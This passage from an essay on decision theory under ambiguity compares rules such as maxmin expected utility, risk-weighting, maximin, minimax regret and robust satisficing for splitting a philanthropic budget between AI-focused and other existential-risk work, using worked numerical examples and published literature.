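Splitting reduces ambiguity only if the two unknown probabilities constrain each other. If one must be 25% whenever the other is 75%, an even split has an expected value of 3 units in either case, which removes the ambiguity. If both could be 25% together, or both 75%, the expected value of the split also ranges from 2.5 to 3.5, so the donor gains nothing by splitting.

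Splitting funds between two projects with independent results is worthwhile for a risk-averse donor, but an ambiguity-averse donor may gain nothing from it, because they could be too optimistic about both projects.

Short and long timelines satisfy Buchak's condition completely, because their probabilities must add up to one. If a probability of 0.15 is too low for short timelines, 0.85 is too high for long ones. Splitting the money protects a funder against mistakes in either direction.

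Uncertainty about whether the work succeeds usually gives a maxmin funder no reason to split its money. Suppose the funder knows that p is 0.5, but thinks each kind of work has somewhere between a 30% and a 90% chance of succeeding and otherwise achieves nothing. Both chances could be 30% at once, so the funder judges every split by that worst case. A unit of AI-focused work is then worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points, and a unit of other work 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05. The funder puts everything into AI-focused work, as it would have done anyway. There could be exceptions, for instance if the two kinds of work rested on opposing theories of how societies avoid disasters, so that evidence for one counted against the other.

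With both kinds of uncertainty together, greater doubt about AI-focused work can, oddly, increase its share of funding under maxmin. Suppose p again ranges from 0.15 to 0.60 and other work has at least a 60% chance of success. If AI-focused work also has at least a 60% chance, its share is 38%. If its lowest admissible chance falls to 40%, its share rises to 48%, because it now takes more AI money to do as much good under short timelines as under long ones. Once the lowest chance drops below about 26%, other work is better at every p in the range, and the AI share falls to zero.

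### Ambiguity about how the world turns out

Suppose, as before, that the short-timeline world is worse by more than the money can make up. A funder who applies maxmin to the value of the whole world then gives the whole budget to AI-focused work instead of choosing the balanced split. However the funder divides the budget, the world's expected value is lowest when short timelines are as likely as possible, so the funder acts as if p were 0.60. At that probability, a unit of AI-focused work is worth 6.8 points and a unit of other work is worth 3.

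If the long-timeline world is the worse one, the funder uses the highest probability of long timelines, 0.85. AI-focused work is then worth 3.2 points a unit and other work 5.25, so the funder spends its whole budget on preventing pandemics and nuclear war. A wider range of forecasts would only strengthen this preference.

Under the smooth model, the whole budget also goes to one cause here. Grants are tiny compared with the difference between the two worlds, so they hardly change the slope of φ, and each extra dollar for the favoured cause is worth about as much as the one before.

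Greaves and colleagues make the same contrast with an election. Catalina wants to improve her country's welfare and can do so later if she has good relations with whichever party wins, but she has no clear idea which party that will be. If she dislikes ambiguity in her own contribution, she should befriend both parties. If she dislikes ambiguity in how the country fares, she should concentrate on the party that would govern worse, because her influence would be most needed there. In the worked example, AI timelines take the place of the election result. A funder can defend a split by pointing to disagreement among forecasters only if the funder dislikes ambiguity in their own contribution.

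### Small sure gains against existential programmes

Ambiguity also affects whether to fund existential-risk work at all. Buchak finds that when a steady programme has the same expected gain as existential insurance and an existential lottery ticket, only ambiguity aversion, not any attitude to risk, can make it the best of the three.

Suppose the insurance lowers the chance of the bad event by somewhere between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and the lottery ticket raises the chance of the good event by somewhere in the same range. The steady programme's effect is known.

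| Programme | Maxmin | α = 0.25 | α = 0.25 with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential insurance | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Existential lottery | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

Under ambiguity aversion alone, the two existential programmes come out equal, because expected utility ignores whether a gain comes in a good or a bad state. Adding risk aversion separates them again. In the last column, the donor calculates Buchak's risk-weighted value for each admissible probability, then averages the best and the worst. The insurance is then slightly ahead of the steady programme, but falls behind if α drops below about 0.22.

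This gives a donor who prefers malaria nets to pandemic preparedness a better argument than risk aversion did, but the argument depends on the original chance of disaster being known. Greaves and colleagues point out that the size of extinction risk is very ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that work to reduce it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous rather than less.

For example, suppose the chance of the bad event could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and the insurance cuts that chance by a tenth of its value. A donor who applies maxmin to the world assumes the 15%, so the insurance is worth 1.5 and the steady programme about 0.94, which reverses the preference for the sure gain. Greaves and colleagues note that the long-run effects of health charities may be at least as ambiguous as those of existential-risk work. If so, even a donor who cares only about their own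 difference can't assume that the nets are the unambiguous choice.

### Who chooses the range

The 5/13 share depends on which probabilities the funder admits, and in the worked example this choice can matter more than the forecasts. Kokotajlo's group gave a range of 0.35 to 0.65 in November, all of it above 4/13, so a maxmin funder who admitted only that range would give everything to AI-focused work. If the funder also admitted Ord's 0.2, the AI share would fall to 5/13, or about 38%. A funder who used only the expert panel's answers, which imply a p well under 0.2, would give AI-focused work nothing.

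Maxmin also ignores how many people hold each view. If a hundred forecasters say 0.5 and one says 0.2, the funder chooses the same budget as if there were one of each. The smooth model avoids this by weighting the views. With 99% of the weight on 0.5, a funder with a logarithmic φ spends the whole budget on AI-focused work.

Klibanoff and colleagues criticise maxmin for a related reason. The rule doesn't distinguish between a person who uses a wide set of probabilities because they have little information and one who has plenty but is very cautious. If the set can contain only probabilities the person believes possible, everyone who uses the rule must be as pessimistic as their beliefs allow. A funder could announce a range of 0.15 to 0.60 because the evidence supports it, or because it likes the resulting budget. Stating and fixing a procedure for choosing the range before anyone calculates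 the budget would make it harder to pick a range that produces a preferred budget.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) defends using a set of reasonable probabilities but not the usual models of ambiguity aversion. He thinks that someone who can't choose between several probabilities should look for a choice that is robust to the differences between them. What counts as robust can depend on which other options are available, so they may break the usual rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the decision. He regards maxmin as a "semi-rational" substitute for people who insist on keeping that rule.

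### New forecasts and broken plans

The most serious objections concern what happens when the funder receives new evidence. Suppose a free evaluation of AI progress will give the right answer 70% of the time, whether timelines are short or long. The best plan a maxmin funder can make before seeing the result is to give two thirds of the money to AI-focused work if the result points to short timelines, and none if it points to long ones. This plan averages 52 points in either case, compared with 44.6 for ignoring the result.

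The funder will not carry out the plan. If the funder updates every admissible p by Bayes' rule, the range becomes 0.29 to 0.78 after a result that points to short timelines and 0.07 to 0.39 after one that points to long timelines. Both ranges contain 4/13, so the funder goes back to the 38% split whatever the result. The stability that made this fixed share attractive therefore keeps the funder from using the evidence as planned, and the funder gives up the 7.4 points that the plan would have gained.

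Here the evaluation at least does no harm, because the funder leaves the balanced split only when every admissible p favours leaving it. But with more than two possible arrival dates, the funder may prefer not to see even free information. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) shows this with examples based on Ellsberg's urn, and the same reasoning applies to timelines. Two programmes with these results provide an example.

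| | AI before 2030 | AI in 2030–2040 | AI after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Programme B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The funder knows that AI has a one-in-three chance of arriving before 2030 but has no idea how the other two thirds divide between the later periods. Programme B has an expected value of 6.7 however they divide, while A's could be as low as 3.3, so the funder prefers B.

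Suppose the funder can learn, for free and with certainty, whether AI will arrive after 2040. If it will, the choice between A and B doesn't matter. If it won't, the chance of arrival before 2030 is between a third and one, and the chance of arrival in 2030–2040 is between zero and two thirds. B's lowest expected value is then 0 and A's is 3.3, so the funder switches to A. But before the funder learns anything, A's lowest expected value is 3.3 and B's is 6.7, so a funder who foresees the switch will refuse the information.

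Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should be embarrassed by such a choice and give up the attitude that led to it. They suggest that people pick the known odds in Ellsberg's urn out of a habit that is useful in ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet with unknown odds often knows more than you do or can influence the result. No one is manipulating the date of transformative AI to make philanthropists lose. But a funder who learns about timelines mainly from grant applicants is dealing with people who know more and want its money, so it has good reason to be wary of the forecasts they choose to show.

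Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that the funder in such a case avoids the news because it worries about what it will do later, not because it dislikes information. If it could bind itself by contract to programme B, it would have no reason to avoid the news. Refusing to listen helps it keep to its plan, much as throwing away cigarettes might help a smoker quit. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because people can't reason away an addiction but can change how they think about probabilities. Siniscalchi answers that if someone has reflected on their preferences and still holds them, a theorist who finds them embarrassing is only expressing his own taste.

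His title refers to three things that nobody can have in full at once: complete freedom in one's attitude to ambiguity; dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan one judged best at the start; and consequentialism, which means deciding only on the basis of what can still happen. Models differ in which one they give up. For instance, a funder could keep to programme B after the news by discarding every probability below one in six for arrival in 2030–2040. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that two funders with identical evidence would then hold different beliefs just because they had started with different plans.

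Another approach keeps maxmin but restricts the order in which news arrives. In the example, the funder ran into trouble because it learned about the latest period first. If it first learns whether AI has arrived before 2030, it has no reason to abandon its plan. The funder gets information in this order by waiting for events, but not from a forecast that rules out late dates.

Later work has tried to narrow the conflict. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that it disappears if we judge consistency by the contingencies a person foresees and plans for. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, describes preferences that allow for ambiguity aversion while keeping information valuable in general. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the standard approach does not explain what makes a belief reasonable, which is the problem facing a funder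 with a dozen conflicting forecasts.

A foundation can also reduce the practical damage by committing in advance to how each possible evaluation result will change its budget, and by making multi-year grants on those terms. But it would have to give up the fixed share, since the best plan in the example above moves two thirds of the budget depending on the result.

### Ambiguity about one's own difference

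Greaves and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes, unlike risk aversion about it, need not lead a donor to reject a stochastically dominant option. If one budget dominates another at every admissible p, it also has the higher expected value at each p, so a maxmin funder will prefer it.

In the earlier case against the 5/13 share, where the long-timeline world started out 50 points better, the all-AI budget dominated the balanced split when p was exactly 0.5. It doesn't dominate when p is 0.15, because the split then has an 85% chance of leaving the world at about 95 points or better, compared with 15% for the all-AI budget. A funder who considers both values of p plausible can therefore choose the split without knowing it to be worse for the world.

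The objection about groups still applies. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two people each choose an urn to bet on, and one ball is drawn from each urn. One person bets on black and the other on red. The first urn is half black and half red, and a winning bet on it saves 10 lives. The second has an unknown mix, and a winning bet on it does slightly more good, say the equivalent of saving 10.5 lives. If the share of either colour in the second urn could be as low as 40%, a maxmin chooser values a bet on it at 4.2 lives and a bet on the first urn at 5. Both people therefore choose the first urn, and exactly one of them wins, saving 10 lives. If both had chosen the second, exactly one would still have won, saving the equivalent of 10.5 lives.

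The two foundations with opposite timeline bets would both mistakenly choose the mixed programme and its certain 35 points. With p between 0.15 and 0.60, the specialist AI programme's expected value could be as low as 12 points, and the specialist pandemic programme's as low as 32. If the foundations assessed their grants together, they would see that the two specialist programmes achieve a combined 80 points whatever the value of p.

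## Maximin and minimax regret

An ambiguity-averse funder still has to decide which probabilities of short timelines to consider, and that decision can determine how the budget is divided. Two older rules avoid this problem by using no probabilities. Under maximin, the funder chooses the option with the best worst outcome. Under minimax regret, the funder calculates how far each option falls short of the best option in each state, then chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

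Maximin is easy to confuse with maxmin expected utility, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists them as separate rules. Maximin compares the outcomes themselves, while maxmin expected utility compares expected values over a set of probabilities. In the worked example, maximin amounts to maxmin expected utility with every p from 0 to 1 admitted.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two ways people can arrive at maximin. Some focus on the worst case because they can't assign precise probabilities. Others know the probabilities but give more weight to the worse cases. The extreme form of this second attitude is Buchak's rule with a risk function that gives no weight to any improvement that isn't certain.

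### Maximin applied to the world

Maximin often gives no guidance to a funder who cares about how the world turns out. Humanity might go extinct whatever the funder pays for, so every budget has the same worst outcome. Comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, doesn't break the tie, because grants change how likely different futures are but rarely change which ones are possible.

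Maximin gives an answer if the funder treats each timeline as a single outcome with a known value. It puts the whole budget into AI-focused work if the short-timeline world is worse by more than the money can make up, and into other work if the long-timeline world is worse by that much. It does so even if the worse timeline has a one-in-a-million chance, whereas under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the funder switches to AI-focused work only when p is at least 0.168.

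The usual formal argument for maximin is weak for a small donor who can't close the gap between the two worlds. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor gave a set of axioms that single out the rule. Puppe and Schlag (2007) show that the axioms still do so if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. But if some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, the axioms also allow a person to ignore those states. For this donor, the worse timeline is such a state, so the axioms would let the donor disregard it and fund whatever helps most in the better one, which is the opposite of what maximin recommends.

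### Two shares that never move

Maximin, applied to the difference the money makes, gives AI-focused work 5/13 of the budget, or 38.5%, because that split achieves 44.6 points under both timelines and any other split achieves less under one of them. The share is the same at every p because the calculation doesn't involve it.

For minimax regret, we first need the best result in each state. If timelines are short, the best budget is all AI-focused work, which achieves 100 points. A budget with an AI share of a achieves 10 + 90a, so its regret is 90(1 − a). If timelines are long, the best budget is all other work, which achieves 60 points. The same budget achieves 60 − 40a, so its regret is 40a. Raising a lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

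90(1 − a) = 40a, so a = 9/13 ≈ 69.2%

| AI share | Regret if short | Regret if long | Largest regret | Lowest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 38.5% | 55.4 | 15.4 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| 50% | 45 | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| 69.2% | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 32.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The economist Charles Manski derived a general formula for dividing a population between two treatments when the planner doesn't know which is better (Manski 2025, *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*). Each treatment's share is the most that could be lost by withholding it from everyone, divided by the sum of that figure for both treatments. Here the funder could lose at most 90 points by giving nothing to AI-focused work and at most 40 by giving nothing to other work, so AI-focused work gets 90/130 of the funding.

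Minimax regret gives the same budget whether the funder cares about how well the world goes overall or only about the difference its donation makes. If the world without the donation is worth S points under short timelines, both the best possible result and the actual result include S, so it cancels out when regret is calculated as the difference between them. By contrast, maximin, Buchak's rule and maxmin all give a small donor who cares about the world overall a reason to put everything into one kind of work.

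The 9/13 share depends on how the funder measures a shortfall. Some analysts express regret as a fraction of the best achievable result. On that measure, giving nothing to AI-focused work loses 90% of the best achievable result under short timelines, and giving nothing to other work loses 67% under long ones, so the AI share falls to 57%. Manski's formula for a planner who cares about the logarithm of welfare also gives 57%. Maximin stays at 5/13 under all these measures because it uses only the ranking of outcomes.

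The two rules agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state. If each kind of work achieved 10 points per unit under its favourable timeline and 2 under the other, both rules would split the money evenly. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the similar conclusion that when all of a donor's options are about equally ambiguous, an even split comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. The worked example departs from an even split because its payoffs are unequal. AI-focused work achieves so much under short timelines that the maximin funder needs less of it to equalise the results under the two timelines, whereas the minimax-regret funder gives it more because leaving it out would cause more regret.

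People who want a cautious policy disagree about whether to use maximin or minimax regret. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake may be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, and would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours the treatment because doing nothing could lose a lake that treatment would have saved. Maximin favours doing nothing because the worst outcome of treatment is a dead lake with poisoned water. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

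### Evidence about timelines

These shares are more stable than any in the earlier sections, but only because neither rule uses evidence about how likely each timeline is. Suppose "short" means before 2031, and by December 2030 everyone agrees that AI is nowhere near transformative. A minimax-regret funder would still give 69% to AI-focused work on December 31, then move all of it to other work the next day, when short timelines had become impossible.

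According to Sadler's *Minimax and the value of information* (2015), the statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1954 that a person who follows maximin might ignore even extensive information. Savage saw this as a serious fault and suggested minimax regret instead. Giovanni Parmigiani later argued that minimax regret has the same flaw.

In the worked example, a minimax-regret funder can at least plan to use evidence. The free evaluation from the previous section gives the right answer 70% of the time. The plan with the smallest maximum expected regret gives everything to AI-focused work after a "short" result and 27% after a "long" one, which reduces that maximum from 27.7 to 19.6. But both timelines are still possible after either result, so a funder who applies the rule again once the result is in goes back to giving AI-focused work 69%.

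Manski recommends applying the rule again in each period, using whatever the planner has learned by then. This works well in the medical programmes he has in mind, because giving different patients different treatments creates an experiment, and the results narrow the range of possible effects of each treatment. A funder who supports both AI safety and biosecurity may likewise learn which grants work, but it won't learn much about when transformative AI will arrive.

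### Which states are on the list

The rules don't account for how likely a state is, so the decision to include one is a major one. Suppose the funder adds a third state in which AI-focused work backfires, perhaps by speeding up dangerous research. Each unit of AI-focused work then does 5 points of harm, while each unit of other work achieves 1 point, so a budget with an AI share of a achieves 10 − 60a points.

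If the AI share is zero, the lowest result in any state is 10 points. Any AI funding lowers the result in the third state below 10, so a funder using maximin cuts the AI share from 38.5% to zero. The funder would make the same cut even if the chance of backfiring were one in a billion.

Minimax regret changes the allocation less. Regret in the new state is 60a, so the funder sets 90(1 − a) equal to 60a and reduces the AI share from 69% to 60%. The share still depends heavily on the size of the imagined harm, and would fall to 15% if each unit did 50 points of harm.

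Suppose the funder also adds the reverse state, in which biosecurity research leaks a pathogen, so that other work does 5 points of harm per unit and AI-focused work achieves 1 point of good. Every way of spending the money could then do harm on balance, so a funder using maximin would keep the money if it were free to. Under minimax regret, it would still spend the whole budget, 60% of it on AI-focused work, because keeping the money would forgo 100 points if timelines were short.

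Minimax regret has its own weakness, because an option the funder rejects can change how it divides the money. For example, an all-or-nothing AI programme might use the whole $100 million, achieve 130 points under short timelines and do 10 points of harm under long ones. Its largest regret is 70, so the funder turns it down. But the programme raises the best achievable result under short timelines from 100 to 130, which increases the regret of every other budget under those timelines. The AI share that the rule recommends rises from 69% to 92%, even though the grants the funder does make are no more effective than before.

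### When ignoring probabilities might be reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue that a just society should give priority to its worst-off members, but he thought the rule suited only special conditions. Gardiner (2004) argues that the same conditions capture a core use of the precautionary principle, and that climate change plausibly meets them. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he develops the idea further. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his view, maximin is reasonable when

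- the decision-maker has no reliable information about probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes considered are realistic.

The funding choice only partly meets these conditions. Forecasts of AI are unreliable, but few people would defend a p of 0.001 or 0.999. The second condition is harder to meet. For climate change, Gardiner can point to estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production, which seems a small price for avoiding catastrophe. In the worked example, maximin guarantees 44.6 points but gives up a chance at 100. If the points are reductions in the risk of extinction, it is hard to see why a funder would care little about the other 55.

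The third condition also fails, because extinction is unacceptable but remains possible under the maximin budget. The fourth, meant to exclude far-fetched states, would rule out a one-in-a-billion disaster but not the possibility that AI safety work speeds up dangerous research. Many people in the field consider that danger realistic, so a funder could meet this condition and still give AI-focused work nothing. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to the whole approach, arguing that precaution consists of many different practices that no single rule captures.

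Manski makes a better case for minimax regret. He considers planners who can't credibly assign probabilities to the possible states, and he values a decision that is not far from the best one in any state. Splitting people between two treatments guarantees that some get the worse one, but it avoids the risk of giving it to everyone. This argument carries over well to the worked example. The 69% split falls at most 27.7 points of expected value short of the best budget for any p, while the maximin split can fall short by as much as 55.4.

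### Harsanyi's criticism

The economist John Harsanyi thought that no one could live by maximin. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) gives the example of a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the flight might crash, maximin recommends the New York job, however safe flying is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi's general objection is that a tiny change in the possibilities, such as adding an extremely unlikely disaster, can completely change what the rule recommends.

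His example also counts against minimax regret. A person who takes the Chicago job and dies loses far more than a person who stays in New York and misses out on better work, so the New York job has the smaller maximum regret. Unlike a funder, the person can't reduce the larger regret by splitting the choice.

Harsanyi also claims that maximin gives sensible advice only when it roughly agrees with expected utility. The worked example fits this claim fairly well. The maximin split loses no expected value at p = 4/13, but few people would defend it at p = 0.9, where it achieves 44.6 points and an all-AI budget has an expected value of 92.

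Rawls answered that maximin was meant for large questions about how to organise society, not small ones. A funder might similarly reserve it for existential risks. Harsanyi replied that his examples work equally well with hundreds of thousands of people, and that nobody had explained why the right principle should change with scale. But he accepted maximin as a convenient approximation in some practical work, such as studies of taxation.

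A better reply for the funder is that people know roughly how often planes crash, but nobody has a comparable record for transformative AI. The lack of a record is a reason to use a range of probabilities rather than ignore probabilities altogether. With a wide range, maxmin expected utility gives the same 5/13 as maximin but still lets the funder change the allocation if the forecasts change enough.

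### Robust satisficing

Some long-term policy analysts look for options that do well enough in many circumstances instead of protecting against the worst one. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method for finding such options that uses computer models to test policies against many possible futures. In one study, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the decision rule behind this work, robust satisficing, which favours the option that gives satisfactory results across the widest range of possibilities.

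To apply it to the worked example, the funder has to choose a satisfactory score, say 40 points. Any AI share from 33% to 50% reaches that score under both timelines. If the funder adds the state in which AI-focused work backfires, no budget reaches 40 points in that state, but these shares are still satisfactory in two of the three states, and no other budget does better. Adding this unlikely state therefore doesn't change which shares are best, whereas under maximin it reduced AI funding to zero.

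However, counting states in this way may reintroduce probabilities. Exactly one state is true, and counting each once looks a lot like treating them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad find this worry hard to answer. For instance, at a threshold of 50 points, no budget is satisfactory under both timelines, so a funder who listed "before 2028" and "2028 to 2030" as two states would favour AI-focused work simply because short timelines had been counted twice.

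They think the rule is easier to defend if the funder counts admissible probabilities instead of states, since there may be no single correct probability that would make the others mistaken. They compare this to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. With p between 0.15 and 0.60 and a threshold of 40 expected points, any AI share from 26% to 61% is satisfactory for every p in the range. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing could be only a first test, after which the funder could choose among the satisfactory budgets on other grounds. A funder already giving 50% to AI-focused work could therefore keep doing so, and one with a best guess for p could pick whichever share between 26% and 61% has the highest expected value.

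Mogensen and Thorstad think the threshold for a satisfactory result must be absolute. RAND's analysts usually define a satisfactory result as one with low regret, so an option that is itself rejected can change which of the others is chosen, as the all-or-nothing AI programme did. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a catastrophe is bad whether or not anyone could have prevented it, so it shouldn't be measured by how far it falls short of the best available result.

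But the budget can depend heavily on where the funder sets the threshold. At 44 points, the satisfactory AI shares run from about 37% to 41%. At 45, no budget is satisfactory at every p in the range. Spending everything on AI-focused work is satisfactory for the most values of p, those above about 0.31. Raising the threshold by that one point therefore moves roughly $60 million to AI-focused work.

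## Which rules give fixed shares, and for which donors

The table shows the share of the budget that each rule gives to AI-focused work in the worked example, at four probabilities of short timelines.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected value, logarithmic returns | 34% | 49% | 63% | 75% |
| Risk-weighting the world, short timelines worse | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
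| Risk-weighting the difference made | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 100% |
| Logarithm of the difference made | 5% | 37% | 69% | 100% |
| Maxmin on the difference made, p plus or minus 0.15 | 0% | 38.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximin on the difference made | 38.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Minimax regret | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Four of the eight rules give a fixed share. Risk-weighting the difference holds AI-focused work at 38.5% while p is between 0.168 and 0.555, and maxmin does so while p is between about 0.158 and 0.458. Maximin and minimax regret each give a share that never changes. Expected value with logarithmic returns funds both kinds of work, in proportions that change with every forecast. The logarithm of the difference does the same while p is between about 0.07 and 0.69, and outside that range gives everything to one kind of work. The remaining two rules keep the same allocation over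 wide ranges of p, but only when they give everything to one kind of work. Both risk-weighted rules use r(p) = p².

### Why the budget sticks

Suppose p is 0.5 and a donor risk-weights the difference their money makes. Starting from zero, each unit they move into AI-focused work adds 5.75 points to the risk-weighted value of the budget until the AI share reaches 38.5%, and each unit after that subtracts 0.75. The best share is therefore 38.5%, where the graph of value against AI share has a kink. At p = 0.3, each unit adds 2.63 points below that share and subtracts 2.83 above it, so the best share is the same. The donor changes it only if p changes so much that value no longer falls on both sides of the kink.

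The kink is at the balanced split because the ranking of the two timelines reverses there, and the donor's weights reverse with it. Maxmin has a kink at the same share.

With a smooth rule, the top of the graph is rounded, so any change in p shifts the peak. Suppose a donor starts at the balanced split with p = 0.5. Moving one unit from other work to AI-focused work raises the expected result by 2.5 points and opens a gap of 13 points between the timelines. The risk-weighting donor subtracts 3.25 points for that gap, so they don't move the unit. For a tenth of a unit, the gain and the penalty both shrink to a tenth, so they still refuse. For the donor who uses a logarithm, the penalty is only 0.45 points for the full unit and about 0.005 for a tenth of a unit. The penalty shrinks much faster than the gain, so this donor always wants to move at least a little.

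The economists Segal and Spivak named these two patterns first-order and second-order risk aversion. According to *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021), someone with first-order risk aversion may buy full insurance even when it costs more than the expected loss, while someone with second-order risk aversion buys full insurance only at a fair price. The balanced split is full insurance against being wrong about timelines. At p = 0.5 it lowers expected value by 15.4 points, and only a donor with first-order risk aversion would accept that reduction.

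Investors can behave in the same way. *Market Allocations under Ambiguity* (Billot, Mukerji and Tallon, 2019) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Dow and Werlang, who showed that an ambiguity-averse investor with no exposure to an uncertain asset will neither buy it nor bet against it over a range of prices. An investor who maximises expected utility would trade as soon as the price differed from the expected return. The 2019 paper adds that rules like Buchak's can produce the same inertia when the odds are known.

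They also describe a condition that explains why donors who are cautious about the whole world get no fixed share. The inertia disappears if the investor already owns other assets whose value depends on the same events, because the investor then uses the new asset to hedge the old ones. For a donor who cares about how the world turns out, everything else in the world is like a very large holding of this kind. If the rest of the world does far worse under short timelines, the donor's budget is too small to make the two timelines equally good, so the donor puts everything into one kind of work or the other, depending on p. A donor who considers only the difference they make starts from zero under both timelines, so they can always reach the kink, where the two timelines are equally good.

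Minimax regret is an exception. The rest of the world cancels out of its calculation, so both kinds of donor can reach its kink, at 69%.

### Telling caution from ambiguity

Two funders can hold the same fixed share, one because it dislikes risk and the other because it doesn't trust any single p. Mukerji and Tallon, in *Ellsberg’s 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, offer a way to tell them apart. An observer compares two assets that have the same possible payoffs but depend on different events. If the range of prices at which a person refuses to trade one asset strictly contains the range for the other, the person treats some of the events as ambiguous.

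For comparison, a funder could imagine two programmes with the same payoffs as in the worked example, but whose results depend on a lottery with published odds. A funder that kept the 38.5% split over the same range of probabilities for AI timelines and the lottery would be showing plain risk aversion. If a second funder kept the split over a wider range for AI timelines, ambiguity would explain the extra width. The difference matters because better forecasting might persuade the second funder to narrow its range, but would not change the first funder's attitude to risk.

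### Diminishing returns

Now suppose that four times the money does only twice the good, and that spending the whole budget on one kind of work still achieves as much as before. The short-timeline result is then 100√a + 10√(1 − a) and the long-timeline result is 20√a + 60√(1 − a). The two results are equal when a is 25/89, or about 28%.

A donor who risk-weights the difference gives that share when p is between about 0.08 and 0.40. Above 0.40 the share rises gradually, to 41% at p = 0.5 and 74% at p = 0.7. Below 0.08 it falls gradually towards 10%. The share is still constant over a range of p, but it no longer jumps to an extreme at either end of that range.

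This mostly helps a foundation, which could adjust its budget over several years instead of closing a programme. But the range of p over which the share stays the same has also moved. Donors with Ord's p of 0.2 and Kokotajlo's earlier 0.5 could agree on 38.5% with constant returns, but with these diminishing returns they would want 28% and 41% respectively.

### A third timeline

Real forecasts cover many possible dates. Let us add a medium timeline in which a unit of AI-focused work achieves 7 points and a unit of other work achieves 4, so that the budget as a whole achieves 10(4 + 3a). There are now three shares at which two of the timelines give the same result:

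- medium and long at 2/7, or 28.6%
- short and long at 5/13, or 38.5%
- short and medium at 1/2, or 50%

Under Buchak's rule, a kink occurs wherever two outcomes change places in the ranking. If the medium timeline has a fixed probability of 0.3 and the risk function is r(p) = p², the share of the donor's budget that goes to short-timeline work rises in steps as short timelines become more likely.

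| Probability of short timelines | AI share |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 0% |
| 0.02 to 0.14 | 28.6% |
| 0.14 to 0.29 | 38.5% |
| 0.29 to 0.37 | 50% |
| Above 0.37 | 100% |

The steps are much narrower than the original flat stretch. A donor who moved from 0.25 to 0.35 would have to change the budget, and with more timelines there could be more steps, each shorter. All of these budgets still carry risk. At 38.5%, for example, the money achieves 44.6 points under the short and long timelines but 51.5 under the medium one.

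The original flat stretch therefore depends on one split giving the same result in every case. Such a split would still exist if the medium timeline were exactly halfway between the other two, with payoffs of 6 and 3.5, because all three results would then be equal at 38.5%. Nothing about AI makes this coincidence likely. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2015) discusses a preference that applies only when a mixture removes all uncertainty, which other economists call sure diversification. A donor who favored the balanced split only for this reason would have no reason to hedge once the medium timeline was included.

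The location of maxmin's kink depends on which probabilities the funder is unsure of. If the funder is confident of a 30% chance of medium timelines but can't say how the rest divides between short and long, the only kink is at 38.5%. If the funder is confident of a 20% chance of short timelines but can't say how the rest divides between medium and long, the only kink is at 28.6%. Maximin and minimax regret stay at 38.5% and 69%, because the medium timeline is never the worst case for either.

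*Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014) looked for these kinks in real choices. 154 students and staff at Berkeley each divided money between three accounts 50 times, at prices that varied at random. Only one account would pay out. Participants knew that the first had a one-in-three chance, but not how the other two thirds was split between the second and third. Someone with smooth preferences would almost never choose exactly equal payoffs at random prices. Some participants often did, most of all between the two accounts with unknown odds.

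However, most participants showed no clear sign of a kink, as Ahn and colleagues could not reject ordinary expected utility for 64% of them. About 18% were measurably ambiguity-averse, or pessimistic in the way that Buchak's rule allows, or both. Participants were playing for small sums of their own, so these figures are weak evidence of how foundations behave. Still, they suggest that an adviser shouldn't assume a cautious donor has the particular kind of caution that keeps budget shares fixed.

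### What a fixed share does with new evidence

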